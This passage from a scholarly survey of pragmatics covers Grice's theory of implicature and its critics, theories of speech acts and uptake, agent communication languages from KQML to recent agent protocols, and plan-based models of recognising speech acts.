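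The second feature is *nondetachability*. The customer can't remove the implied request by rephrasing, since "The bank has refused my card once more" conveys it just as well. Implicatures that depend on Manner are an exception, as the singer's review shows. Third, a conversational implicature is not part of the conventional meaning of the words, although one that people rely on often enough may eventually become part of it. Fourth, what the speaker said can be true while what she implicated is false. For example, there may be a garage round the corner, but its pumps may be empty. Fifth, an implicature can be indeterminate. When several suppositions would each explain a remark, the speaker may have implicated only that one or another of them is true, as with the friend who hasn't been to prison yet.

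None of these works reliably as a test. "Mary decided to buy a bat" leaves it open whether she wants a piece of sports equipment or a small mammal. A speaker can rule out either reading without contradiction, but the choice between them is part of what she said, not an implicature. Nor can a speaker always cancel what he means but doesn't say outright, as an example Allott adapts from Kent Bach shows. A claims that no part of *The Marriage of Figaro* is in a minor key, and B replies that the first aria of the fourth act is in F minor. B surely means that part of the opera is in a minor key, though he doesn't say so in those words. He can't cancel this because it follows logically from what he did say.

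Grice's treatment of "and" faces a similar problem. An insurer might tell Mary that she will get nothing if she left the window open and a thief got in. We understand the condition to be that the thief got in *through that window*. If this extra meaning were merely an implicature, it should not affect whether the insurer pays, but it seems to. Many theorists now count such additions as part of what the speaker asserts, while others conclude that some implicatures can occur inside larger sentences. Grice later said that his five features did not define implicature and could at most make a good initial case for one.

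### What "cooperative" means

The label "cooperative principle" has misled many readers. Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, complained of "cooperation drift", in which linguists slide from Grice's technical term to the everyday idea of being helpful, harmonious or easy to understand. She gives a real exchange from a party in an English department, where a lecturer asked a newly appointed poet what sort of poetry he wrote and he replied, "Name me six poets." His reply was aggressive, but it clearly meant that the lecturer knew too little about poetry to be worth answering. The lecturer could work this out only by assuming that the reply was relevant to her question. Davies adds that the principle often makes the hearer's job harder, because it allows speakers to leave things out.

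To explain why hearers are entitled to assume that speakers will follow the maxims, Grice gave what he called a dull answer, that people do in fact talk this way, having learned to as children, and would find it an effort to stop. He also wanted to show that the practice is reasonable. For a time he was attracted by the idea of a sort of contract. A driver struggling with a stranded car may half expect a passer-by to help, but once the passer-by has joined him under the bonnet, he expects a good deal more, and the helper can't simply leave. But this comparison fits quarrels and letters badly, and Grice also felt that someone who talks irrelevantly or obscurely has mainly let himself down, not his audience.

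He therefore hoped to show instead that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, such as learning things and influencing people, must have an interest in taking part in exchanges that are worthwhile only if people generally follow the maxims. Grice was uncertain whether this conclusion could be reached, and fairly sure that he couldn't reach it himself until he understood relevance better. The argument also has a gap, because someone can break the maxims and still benefit from others following them, as successful liars do.

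Davies argues that Grice's real concern was rationality, not cooperation. The word "cooperation" hardly appears in Grice's other writings, whereas rationality recurs throughout his work on meaning, ethics and metaphysics. The philosopher Asa Kasher had gone further in 1976, calling the cooperative principle "wrong and needless" and proposing that hearers assume a speaker is a rational agent unless they have reason not to.

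### Too many implicatures, and too many readings

The American philosopher Wayne Davis is one of the most thorough critics of Grice's theory. In a book on implicature, Davis (1998) argued that the theory does not work, and he updates the argument in his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

He objects first that Grice's reasoning yields implicatures that nobody makes. If I say "Some athletes smoke," you will often conclude that not all of them do. The usual explanation is that "all" would have been more informative, so that by the first maxim of Quantity I would have used it if I could. But "Several athletes smoke" would have been more informative too, and so would "13% of all athletes smoke". The same argument should make you conclude that it is not the case that several athletes smoke, or that 13% do, and you don't. Grice's French example raises a related problem. There he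 concluded that the speaker *doesn't know* anything more specific. Why, then, does someone who says "some" usually convey that "all" is *false*, and not that she has no idea? Davis thinks the argument looks convincing only because we already know which answer it ought to give. (Probabilistic models, treated later, put numbers on the choice between "some" and "all".)

His second objection concerns condition 2, that we *have* to suppose the speaker thinks *q*. Usually, several suppositions would do. A truck driver stuck in a blizzard tells his dispatcher that the weather's lovely. Grice would say that the driver has flouted Quality and must mean the opposite. But metaphor also flouts Quality, so he could mean that he and his partner in the cab are getting on well. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" might mean that she left a few, that she has lost count, or, as a joke, that she ate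 them all. Allott makes the same criticism more mildly, saying that the maxims may alert a hearer to an implicature, but Grice's pattern of reasoning doesn't explain how the hearer arrives at *q*.

Grice's defenders have tried to repair his account in several ways. Saul (2001), in *Wayne A. Davis, Implicature*, disagreed with Davis "both in general and in detail", but thought that the problems he raised should give any follower of Grice pause. She and Mitchell Green proposed reading Grice's conditions as norms that settle what a speaker can properly implicate, rather than what she happens to have in mind. Davis replied that all three readings of the cookie remark are proper and none is required. Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, first defended a normative reading but gave it up because she could not find norms that held independently of the particular speaker. She instead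 proposed an account based on the speaker's intentions, which has a normative element but does not require that the hearer be able to calculate the implicature. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, also starts from intentions. In her view, what a hearer infers is not an implicature unless the speaker intended it, and what the speaker intended is an implicature even if the hearer misses it, provided that the speaker made her intention available.

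Patrick Rysiew suggested a simpler change, replacing "has to think *q*" with "probably thinks *q*". Working out an implicature then becomes a search for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did, which is how most theorists now see it. Davis objects that a speaker can implicate something even when the evidence does not favour it over the alternatives. That seems tolerable, since a hearer with such poor evidence will often misunderstand. Rysiew's change handles the truck driver and the cookies fairly well but helps less with the athletes. To explain why I said "some", you need to know which other words I might have been expected to use, and Grice's maxims do not determine that.

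### Evidence from Madagascar

The linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan questioned whether people everywhere follow the maxims. *The universality of conversational postulates* (Keenan, 1976) reported that speakers of Malagasy in Madagascar regularly give less information than the other person needs, even when they have it. Asked where his mother is, a man may answer, "She is either in the house or at the market." English speakers would conclude that he doesn't know which. Malagasy hearers usually do not, because they don't expect people to meet one another's need for information. News is scarce and highly sought after, and a person who has some gains a certain prestige while he keeps it to himself. Keenan called for careful comparison between cultures rather than discarding Grice's analysis.

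Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, replied that Keenan's evidence supports the maxim of Quantity, because what matters is whether hearers draw conclusions when speakers break the maxim, not how often speakers break it. The man gains prestige from his answer only if his hearer notices that he could have said more, which requires the hearer to have some idea of how much would have been enough. In another of Keenan's examples, someone asks how to open a door and is told, "If one doesn't open it from the inside, the door won't open." Logically, this would be true even of a door that was permanently sealed. Prince assumes that the questioner nevertheless concludes that the door will probably open from the inside, and she derives that conclusion from the maxim of Quantity. She says that to refute the maxim, one would have to find people who, on hearing that John has one leg, concluded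 only that he has at least one.

Prince's argument about the mother is persuasive, but her argument about the door is weaker because, as she acknowledges, Keenan never reported what the questioner came to believe. Even if Prince is right about both, an important part of Keenan's finding still holds. The same vague answer conveys ignorance in one place and superiority in another, so a hearer who knows the maxims but not the local customs will misinterpret it.

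In *The case*, Senft (2008) raises a harder problem from the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. He reports that speakers of Kilivila do not observe Quality or Manner, because they talk by default in *biga sopa*, a register of joking, lying or indirect speech that nobody vouches for. If so, Trobriand hearers can't start by presuming that a speaker is being truthful. But the islanders name this register and distinguish it from others, so they evidently know what it would be like for speakers to vouch for what they say.

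### Speakers with opposed interests

Kasmirli opens her thesis with an exchange from June 1966, when the film producer Samuel Bronston was under oath at a bankruptcy hearing, facing lawyers who were looking for his company's overseas assets. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The lawyer took this to mean that Bronston himself had never had one, and moved on. Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1973. Chief Justice Burger agreed that in casual conversation the answer might reasonably imply that Bronston had never had a personal account, but wrote that perjury did not extend to what a witness merely implied,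 and that it was the questioner's job to press for a direct answer.

Steven Pinker, and separately Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides, have argued that Grice is unrealistic in assuming that people in conversation work towards a common goal, because so many conversations take place between adversaries. The Bronston case would be awkward for Grice if his theory required speakers actually to cooperate, but his first condition requires only that we may *presume* they do. Bronston's answer misled the lawyer because the lawyer presumed he was cooperating. Experienced opponents presume less, as in a cross-examination cited by Stephen Levinson. The prosecutor asks whether something happened on many occasions, and the defendant says, "Not many." Between friends this would convey that it had happened sometimes, but the prosecutor does not rely on that and asks, "Some?" Levinson takes this as evidence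 for the cooperative principle, because the implicature fails when cooperation fails.

Other implicatures arise even when the speaker is openly hostile. In Allott's example, an interrogator tells a prisoner, "Enjoy your cigarette! It's the last one you'll ever have." The prisoner understands that he is going to be shot. To do so, he needs to believe only that the interrogator wants him to understand and has chosen his words accordingly, not that the two of them share a purpose. Allott concludes that for implicatures "cooperation may be dispensable; rationality is essential". This fits the evidence better than Levinson's view does. The prosecutor's caution has a simpler explanation, since a defendant who chooses his words rationally has good reason to admit as little as possible.

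### Fewer principles

Linguists have mostly kept the outline of Grice's theory and tried to reduce the number of maxims. Laurence Horn kept Quality and reduced the rest to two opposing principles. The Q-principle is to say as much as you can, which serves the hearer, and the R-principle is to say no more than you must, which saves the speaker effort. "He entered a house" conveys that the house wasn't his own under Q, since the speaker would otherwise have said so. "He broke a finger" conveys that the finger was his own under R, since the hearer will assume this without being told. Grice had noticed the same contrast. Horn's critics ask why Q applies to the house and R to the finger, and the principles alone do not seem to explain this.

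Levinson proposes three principles, each with a matching rule of thumb for the hearer. The hearer can assume that what the speaker doesn't say is not so (Q), that what she describes simply is the normal case (I), and that what she describes in an unusual way is not normal (M). For example, a hearer who is told that Mary got the machine to stop, rather than that she stopped it, will suspect that she didn't just press the button. When the principles conflict, Levinson gives Q priority over M, and M over I. But that ranking wrongly predicts that a speaker who says "I broke a finger" broke someone else's. Yan Huang generally puts the speaker's economy first instead, which wrongly predicts that a man who "went into a house" went into his own.

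Levinson's rules have a more serious limitation, at least for anyone interested in what a bank's customer wants. They are meant only for generalized implicatures, such as what people usually convey by "some" or "a house", so they do not cover the garage and reference letter examples or the request in "My card was declined again".

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson dropped the cooperative principle and all the maxims. In their relevance theory, an utterance is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge and the less mental effort it takes to process. Suppose a doctor can tell a patient that she is ill, that she has flu, or that either she has flu or 29 is the square root of 843. The second is the most relevant, because it tells her more than the first, and the third takes extra effort for no gain. Sperber and Wilson hold that by openly addressing a hearer, a speaker gives the hearer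 grounds to expect that the utterance is worth attention and is the most relevant one the speaker is able and willing to produce. The hearer can therefore consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that is relevant enough.

This is a claim about how minds work, not a set of standards for speakers, and it comes closer than Grice did to describing a procedure. It also covers implied premises. If Amelia turns down a glass of Chilean red with "I don't drink cheap wine," Benjamin has to supply the premise that his wine is cheap to conclude that she is refusing it, and she meant him to infer both. The theory can also account for the interrogator, because it does not require a shared purpose.

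The main weakness of relevance theory is that nobody can measure relevance. Any statement has endlessly many consequences, and Sperber and Wilson have no unit for mental effort. Davis gives the example of Alan asking Barb whether she is going to Paul's party. She says, "I have to work," meaning that she isn't going. But the theory doesn't rule out that some other conclusion, such as that she isn't going anywhere, might give Alan more consequences for the same effort. And since the theory requires speakers to be only as relevant as they are willing to be, Barb might have preferred to dodge the question. Relevance theory is therefore open to the same complaint as Grice's theory, that it explains an interpretation only after we know what the interpretation is.

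Linguists have not agreed on a replacement for Grice's maxims. Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, reviews half a century of attempts to merge them and finds no consensus on which belong together. She keeps Grice's four categories, gives them plainer names, and adds a fifth for social conformity. She also rewrites the maxims as descriptions of what people expect from one another, because Grice's imperatives make them look like advice on how to talk well. Some designers of dialogue systems have used them as such advice.

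## Speech acts and the hearer's recognition of what the speaker is doing

A man tells his neighbour, "I'm going to pay you back for that." The neighbour knows what the words mean and what "that" refers to, but he may still wonder whether the man is making a promise or a threat. Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), use this sentence to show that understanding people requires recognizing what they are doing as well as what they are saying. Grice's maxims don't help the neighbour much, since a promise and a threat could be equally relevant, informative and clear.

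J. L. Austin, a colleague of Grice's at Oxford, gave the first systematic account of speech acts in lectures at Harvard in 1955, twelve years before Grice lectured there. The lectures appeared as a book in 1962, after Austin's death.

### Three acts in one utterance

Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, distinguished three things a person does in speaking. The locutionary act is uttering certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, such as warning, ordering or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them, such as alarming or persuading someone. In one of Austin's examples, someone says "Shoot her!", meaning shoot by "shoot" and referring to a particular woman by "her". Saying this is the locutionary act, and urging, advising or ordering the hearer to shoot her is the illocutionary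 act. If the speaker persuades the hearer, that is the perlocutionary act.

A bank customer who types "My card was declined again" says that the bank has refused her card, and in saying this she also complains and asks for help. Her message may get the clerk to remove a block, or it may merely irritate him.

Austin used the term "force" for the kind of illocutionary act that an utterance performs. A speaker can usually make the force explicit, as in "I warn you that the bull is loose", but cannot alarm people by saying "I alarm you that the bull is loose." Austin added that a judge who heard what was said should be able to decide which illocutionary act the speaker performed, but not what effects it had. He also tried using the phrases "in saying" and "by saying" to distinguish illocutionary acts from effects, but admitted that this test fails. For example, "In saying that, he was making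 a mistake" is good English, but making a mistake is not an illocutionary act.

But illocutionary acts have effects of their own. Austin held that a speaker has not warned an audience unless they hear the words and take them in a certain way. He called this "uptake", which generally means understanding both the meaning and the force of what is said. An illocutionary act also "takes effect", so that once someone has named a ship the *Queen Elizabeth*, calling it the *Generalissimo Stalin* is out of order. Many also invite a response, as an offer invites acceptance.

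Austin insisted that every illocutionary act, even one without words, follows a convention. He admitted that it is hard to say where conventions begin and end, because a man can warn somebody by swinging a stick.

### Thin ice and the umpire

Strawson agreed that some illocutionary acts depend on convention. When the foreman of a jury says "guilty" at the right moment, the rules of the court make his word a verdict. Similarly, an umpire can give a batsman out by saying "out", but a spectator cannot.

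But someone who tells a skater "The ice over there is very thin" can be warning her without following any convention beyond those that give the words their meaning. Likewise, a speaker's situation, manner and intentions can make "Don't go" an entreaty even if he does not kneel or raise his arms. Strawson wrote that supposing every entreaty must follow a convention would be like supposing every love affair must follow the *Roman de la Rose*, the medieval poem of courtly love.

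The two sorts of act also fail in different ways. If an umpire properly gives a batsman out, the batsman is out and breaks the rules if he stays at the crease. But the skater may understand the warning and skate on without breaking any rule.

Strawson used Grice's account of communicative intention to explain what warnings and entreaties have in common. The speaker wants the hearer to recognize what he is trying to do, so he has a motive to make it plain. He can also speak with authority about his intentions, though not about their results. This is why "I warn you that" works and why nobody says "I insinuate that". A person who insinuates wants the hearer only to suspect his intention, like the employee who half-disguised his smile at bridge. A person who shows off usually impresses the audience less if they recognize the attempt.

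Orders fall between warnings and verdicts. An officer relies on the soldier to recognize what he wants, but also on rules that attach consequences to disobedience. Strawson therefore warned against expecting every speech act to fall at one end or the other.

### An intention that recognition fulfils

Grice defined meaning something in terms of the response a speaker wants from a hearer, such as a belief or an action. This makes successful communication depend on too much. Suppose a clerk tells a customer that her card will work tomorrow, and she understands him but thinks he is lying. He has still told her something, even though she does not believe it.

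Searle had already objected that producing a belief is a perlocutionary effect, and that the illocutionary effect is simply the hearer's understanding. Bach and Harnish built their theory on this point. In their view, the hearer fulfils a communicative intention simply by recognizing it. The speaker intends to express an attitude, such as a belief or a desire, and communication succeeds when the hearer identifies that attitude in the way the speaker intended. The clerk has therefore communicated with the customer and failed only to convince her. By the same standard, a support system that correctly identifies her request but refuses it has succeeded as a hearer.

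Bach and Harnish also set out the inference that the speaker intends the hearer to make. In its simplest form, the hearer concludes in turn that

1. the speaker is uttering a certain expression;
2. the speaker means such-and-such by it;
3. the speaker is saying that so-and-so;
4. the speaker is doing such-and-such.

The hearer draws the first conclusion from hearing the words, and each later conclusion from the one before it together with what Bach and Harnish call mutual contextual beliefs. These are mutual beliefs that the situation or the utterance brings to mind, and they need not be true.

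The hearer uses such beliefs differently at different steps. "I had the book stolen" could mean that a thief took the speaker's book or that the speaker hired someone to steal it. If both people mutually believe that the speaker wanted the book, the hearer can choose the second meaning at step 2. At step 3, the hearer works out which book it was. The last step can take some ingenuity. A woman who tells a man "I love you like my brother" is probably telling him that her feelings are not romantic. A soldier who says it to a comrade may be telling him how much he cares about him. If both people know that the speaker hates his brother, the speaker is telling the hearer that he hates him too.

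The hearer also relies on presumptions that the whole community shares. People presume that they speak the same language, that anyone who says something to someone has some recognizable illocutionary intent, and that a speaker who could be speaking literally is doing so. Without the presumption of intent, the hearer could not rule out that the speaker was reciting lines or practising his English.

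The four steps take the clerk as far as reading the card message as a literal report that the bank has refused the customer's debit card again. Bach and Harnish add further steps for indirect acts such as her request, but their scheme lists what a hearer may draw on without explaining how he picks the right conclusion. The neighbour can presume that the man who promised to "pay him back" means something by it. To decide what, he must select from everything the two of them mutually believe. This gap is no great fault in the theory, because Bach and Harnish were mainly analysing what communication requires, but a programmer could not simply have coded the four steps.

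### Warnings that nobody understands

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart soon gave Strawson a counterexample to Austin's claim about uptake: a man can leave someone a bequest even if nobody ever reads his will. Strawson considered requiring only that the speaker *aim* at uptake, but a man might also make a valid gift without expecting anyone to find out. Strawson settled for the weaker claim that this aim is a standard but not invariable part of illocutionary acts.

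William Alston went further in a 2000 book, denying that any illocutionary act requires uptake. If I ask you to bring me a towel and you don't hear me, my purpose has failed, but in his view I still asked you.

De Gaynesford (2017), in *Uptake in action*, replies that asking *you* for a towel differs from merely asking for one, which I can do in an empty house. He thinks that once I learn you didn't hear, it would be odd to insist "Well, I did tell you!" and natural to retreat to "Well, I did try to tell you." McDonald (2020), in *Your word against mine*, also thinks uptake is necessary, but she finds nothing unnatural in "I asked you to bring me a towel, but you didn't hear me." She thinks the sentence probably reports only that the speaker uttered an imperative. Since two defenders of uptake disagree about what sounds natural here, ordinary usage is unlikely to settle the question.

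De Gaynesford argues that some acts need uptake and others don't. I can curse the government or describe myself as a socialist with nobody listening, but I can't entreat or thank you unless you, the person I am addressing, grasp what I am doing. For some acts, it is enough that a witness understands. A chairman may still have adjourned a meeting when the committee was shouting too loudly to hear him, provided that the secretary understood him. De Gaynesford points out that Austin was guarded about the need for uptake. Austin wrote that without it an act would not be "happily, successfully performed", and in his terminology an unhappy act may still be an act, whereas an unsuccessful one is not.

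These distinctions matter most in a debate about refusing sex. Since the 1990s the philosopher Rae Langton has argued that a speaker can lose the power to perform certain acts if hearers do not take her words seriously. In de Gaynesford's illustration, a woman cries that a wolf is coming, and her audience thinks she is joking or looking for attention. If a warning requires uptake, she has been unable to warn them, even though she chose the right words and they heard them. Langton held that a woman is silenced in the same way when she says "no" to a man and he fails to recognize it as a refusal.

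Some critics reject the uptake requirement because it implies that this woman has not refused. McDonald accepts this but denies that it excuses the man, because not refusing is different from consenting. The man wrongs her both by going ahead and by failing to recognize what he should have recognized. This answers the moral worry, but the woman still cannot truthfully say, "I refused." A theory that separates performing an act from getting it understood avoids this result. McDonald reads Bach and Harnish as separating the two, since for them a speaker performs the act by expressing the intention, whether or not anyone recognizes it.

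De Gaynesford explains why Langton could not easily accept that solution. If the woman issued her warning but failed to get it across, she was ineffectual, but nobody silenced her. He adds that freedom of speech does not give anyone a right to an attentive audience. Langton's argument therefore requires that there was no warning at all without uptake, and de Gaynesford thinks such a claim is true only of acts that depend on uptake.

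Some recent theorists give hearers even more power. On what McDonald calls the constitution theory, a hearer who takes an utterance as a certain act can make it that act, whatever the speaker intended. If a manager tries to give an order but her staff treat it as a request, she may have made a request. McDonald prefers the ratification theory, on which the hearer can only make the intended act succeed or fail, so the manager has tried to give an order and failed.

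McDonald illustrates the stakes with a 1952 case. A police officer on a London rooftop was holding a teenager, Derek Bentley, and telling Bentley's armed friend Chris to hand over his gun. Bentley reportedly shouted, "Let him have it, Chris!" Chris opened fire and killed another officer. The court took Bentley's words as incitement to murder, and he was hanged the next year. If Bentley meant that Chris should surrender the gun, on the ratification theory he tried and failed to order him to surrender it. On the constitution theory, Chris's interpretation could still make Bentley guilty of incitement. McDonald concedes that the two readings may differ in what Bentley said rather than in the force of his words.

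One of McDonald's arguments against the constitution theory is that illocutionary acts change people's rights and obligations, and that nobody can exercise this power unintentionally. She limits this claim to ordinary conversation, where people can usually take back a slip. It therefore doesn't cover Strawson's bridge player, who lets slip the word "redouble" and in strict play may have to stand by it.

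### Convention, function and commitment

Other philosophers think that Strawson and his successors gave intention too large a role. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, Ruth Millikan defends convention but defines it unusually. A convention, in her view, is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce from earlier examples, and its form is partly arbitrary because a different form could have served as well. It need not be a rule, and most people need not follow it. Wearing white for tennis is a convention even where nobody cares what players wear.

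When someone says "Open the door", the speaker usually wants the door open and the hearer opens it. People keep using imperatives because hearers comply often enough to make them worth using. Millikan therefore classifies most illocutionary acts by their purpose, which for her includes the effects that have kept words and behaviour in use. On this view, a dog that scratches at the door is literally asking to go out, even though it does not intend anyone to recognize its intentions. A practical joker who says "Open the door" only to set off a booby trap is still using words whose function is to get the door opened.

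The remark about thin ice has the ordinary function of a statement, which is to produce a belief. It is also a warning because the speaker's more specific purpose is to put the skater on her guard. Millikan suggests that he might succeed even if the skater never recognized this purpose. If the villagers think the woman is joking about the wolf but glance round nervously and see it, she has perhaps warned them. An umpire's "out" belongs near the other end of a continuum, where we classify acts by their consequences under the rules. Millikan sees many cases in between and no sharp boundary. Her theory is less decisive about jokes and misused words. She says it is largely up to us whether someone who jokingly asks you to leave has really asked you to leave.

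Marina Sbisà thinks that most readers of Austin have concentrated on uptake and neglected how an act "takes effect". *Uptake and conventionality in illocution* (Sbisà, 2009) argues that all illocutionary acts are conventional because their effects are conventional, whether or not the means of performing them are. *The Austinian Conception of Illocution and its Implications for Value Judgments* (Sbisà, 2014) describes these effects as changes in what people may, must or need not do. A promise commits the speaker and gives the hearer a right. A warning puts an obligation on the hearer and exempts the speaker, so a skater who has been warned must look out for herself and cannot complain that nobody told her.

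Such changes last only while people agree that the act took place. If everyone treats a marriage as real but the bridegroom turns out to have a wife already, the marriage never existed, whereas no discovery can undo a broken window. For Sbisà, uptake is this agreement that the act took place, and we presume it unless somebody objects. An obviously wrong interpretation usually has no effect because others will not share it, but a plausible one that nobody disputes can settle which act a vague utterance performed. This seems right for the manager whose staff treat her order as a request, since she can object. Sbisà leaves open whether a reasonable effort to secure uptake is enough to perform the act, but if it is, the woman who said "no" did refuse.

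Bart Geurts proposed in 2019 that commitment should replace intention altogether in explaining speech acts. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, sets out the proposal before attacking it. On this view, a speaker who asserts something becomes committed to the hearer to act consistently with its truth. If the hearer relies on the assertion and it turns out to be false, she may hold him responsible. A speaker who makes a promise is committed to a goal that he will bring about, while a speaker who makes a request or gives an order is committed to a goal that the hearer will bring about. A commitment is a social relation and can exist without either person being aware of it.

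This theory treats warnings and verdicts alike. The man who mentions the thin ice must act as though it is thin, and the umpire must act as though the batsman is out. Harris objects that a verdict requires much more than that. Two deluded people could commit themselves to acting as a married couple and still not be married, because marriage depends on an institution. People from different societies can assert things to each other or ask each other questions, but what counts as marrying varies from one society to another.

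Harris has a second complaint about misunderstandings. Geurts requires the hearer to accept a speech act, so if a man makes a prediction and his hearer mistakes it for a promise, he has apparently not performed the act of predicting. Harris prefers to say that the man made a prediction and the hearer misunderstood it. He also imagines two people who both come to believe that one of them committed himself to the opposite of what he said. On Geurts's theory the original commitment would still exist, but it would not influence what either of them did. This is a good objection for private conversation, but it is weaker where there is a record, because a third party can hold people to a commitment they have both forgotten.

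### Messages between programs

Programs that exchange messages leave records, and in the 1990s their designers had to choose between intention and commitment. They wanted programs from different organizations to work together, so they designed languages in which each message carries a label for its illocutionary act. One of these was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of an American research programme early in the decade. Its labels included "tell", "ask-one" and "achieve". The label was separate from the content, much as Austin had separated force from meaning. At first, KQML's designers explained the labels only informally.

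The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry body founded in 1996, gave its own language, FIPA-ACL, exact definitions in a logic of belief and intention. A program may send "inform" with the content *p* only if it believes *p* and does not believe that the receiver already has an opinion about *p*. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe *p*. For "request", the sender must believe that the receiver can perform the action and must not believe that the receiver already intends to perform it. The intended effect is that the receiver does it.

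These definitions resemble Grice's, but they remove the hearer's hardest task, which is recognizing the speaker's intention. Under the FIPA specification, a program that observes a message should conclude that the sender intends the effect associated with the message's label, so it only has to read one field. If a bank's support program asks its fraud-checking program about a card and gets back an "inform" with the content "blocked", it doesn't need to consider whether the message is a threat.

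Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that nobody could check whether a program complied with the standard, because an observer can see the messages but not the sender's beliefs. A rival company's program could send an "inform" message whose contents it had marked internally as false, and no one outside the company could prove the violation. Many programs also have no component that anyone could confidently identify as a belief.

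Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If a shop's program informs a buyer's program that a kettle costs £30, the shop is committed to that price, and anyone with the messages and the receipt can check whether it charged more. The commitment can also survive a change in the shop's software. For dealings between organizations that do not trust each other, Singh's objection seems decisive. But a public commitment is useful only once everyone agrees on what the message committed the sender to. KQML and FIPA-ACL messages carry a label that largely settles this, but a customer's ordinary English sentence has no such label.

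The best-known protocols for language-model agents mostly define neither beliefs nor commitments. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and revised during 2025, connects a model to outside tools and data. Its messages are requests, responses and notifications, but a "request" is only a message that expects a reply. Since a June 2025 revision, a tool's server can ask the user for information, and the user's software can answer "accept", "decline" or "cancel". These answers distinguish consent, refusal and closing the window without choosing.

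Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, lets agents pass tasks to one another. It labels a task with a state such as "working", "input-required", "completed" or "rejected", so outsiders can follow its progress, much as Singh wanted. The state does not specify what the agent owes anyone if the task fails. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, comes closer to his proposal. Its signed "mandates" record what a user has authorized an agent to buy, so a bank or court can later compare the purchase with the permission.

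An Agent2Agent message also records whether the client or the remote agent sent it, but it has no required label for its force, and its content can be ordinary prose. If one agent writes to another, "This card will be declined tomorrow," the protocol does not indicate whether that is a forecast, a warning or a threat. The receiving model has to infer this from the words and the context, as a human clerk would.

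## Recognising intentions by inferring the speaker's plan

In the late 1970s Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, who had worked together at the University of Toronto, wrote programs for choosing and interpreting speech acts. They took from Grice, Strawson and Searle the idea that a speaker intends the hearer to recognize what he is trying to do, and from artificial intelligence a way to represent what he is trying to do as a plan. Hobbs and Evans (1980), in *Conversation As Planned Behavior*, thought planning was perhaps the most promising working hypothesis for the whole study of conversation.

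### Speech acts as steps in a plan

A planning program starts with a goal and a description of the world, and searches for a series of actions that would achieve the goal. It describes each kind of action with an operator, which lists the action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (what will be true afterwards). An operator may also have a body, which describes how the agent performs the action. The program looks for an operator whose effects include the goal. If that operator's preconditions don't hold yet, they become further goals, and the program keeps searching until it reaches an action the agent can do now.

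In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) treated informing and requesting as operators that change what people believe and want, rather than where things are. The definitions below come from Perrault and Allen's version in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980).

| | INFORM (that P) | REQUEST (an action) |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The speaker knows that P and wants to inform the hearer of it | The speaker wants the hearer to do the action |
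| Body | The hearer believes that the speaker wants the hearer to know that P | The hearer believes that the speaker wants the hearer to do the action |
| Effect | The hearer knows that P | The hearer wants to do the action |

The body comes from Grice. A speaker can't directly give a hearer a belief or a desire. She can only get him to recognize what she wants him to believe or do, and he then decides whether to believe or do it. Perrault and Allen made this decision a separate step and admitted that their version of it was simplistic, since recognizing the speaker's wish is enough to persuade the hearer. Cohen and Perrault had already noticed an odd consequence of modelling persuasion so crudely. After telling a lie that the hearer accepted, a speaker could take his belief as grounds for believing the lie herself.

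Perrault, Allen and Cohen, in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, describe OSCAR, a program that used such operators to decide what to say. Suppose OSCAR's goal is to enter a room with a closed door, and the user is inside. The user can open the door but has to want to, so OSCAR makes a request to bring that about. If the user needs a key and doesn't know where it is, OSCAR adds a second speech act: "Please open the door. The key is in the closet." If it has a record that the user already wants to open the door, it makes no request. Searle had listed a condition on requests that it should not be obvious the hearer will do the thing anyway, and he suspected that this condition applied to more than speech. Cohen and Perrault confirmed that requests need no special rule for this, because a planner never adds steps to achieve what is already true.

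Questions were harder to define. A question is a request that the hearer inform the speaker of something, but someone who asks Joe where Mary is cannot plan for him to tell her that Mary is in the kitchen, because then she would already know. She only has to believe that Joe knows. In logical notation, with B(Joe, …) for "Joe believes that …", the difference lies in the position of "there is some place *x*":

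- ∃*x* B(Joe, Mary is at *x*): there is some place where Joe believes Mary to be.
- B(Joe, ∃*x* Mary is at *x*): Joe believes that Mary is somewhere or other.

Only the first makes Joe worth asking. Cohen and Perrault therefore added an operator for telling someone the value of a description, whose precondition has the first form.

Cohen and Perrault also required that operators combine properly, but their own first definitions failed this test. Suppose a speaker wants to say to John, "Ask Tom to tell you where the key is." Under those definitions, she could plan this only if she already believed that John thought Tom knew, even though John would gather that from being asked. They solved the problem by rewriting the precondition and giving every speech act the side effect that the hearer learns what the speaker takes for granted.

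### From the utterance back to the plan

A hearer observes an action and has to work out the plan behind it. Allen and Perrault gave rules for this in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (1979). The basic rule is that a hearer who believes someone wants to do an action may plausibly believe that they want its effects. If I see you put the kettle on, I can guess that you want hot water, though you may want steam to open an envelope.

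With W(A, …) for "A wants …", the rule is

B(S, W(A, *action*)) → B(S, W(A, *effect*)),

where the arrow means "makes plausible" rather than "proves". Two other rules matter here. Someone who wants a precondition of an action to hold may want the action itself. And someone who wants to know whether something is so may want it to be so, or may want it not to be.

These rules would let S work out the plans of a burglar, who would much prefer that S didn't. To cover communication, Allen and Perrault placed each rule inside what A wants S to recognize. The basic rule becomes: if S believes that A wants S to recognize A's intention to do an action, S may plausibly believe that A wants S to recognize A's intention to achieve its effects. In symbols,

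B(S, W(A, B(S, W(A, *action*)))) → B(S, W(A, B(S, W(A, *effect*)))).

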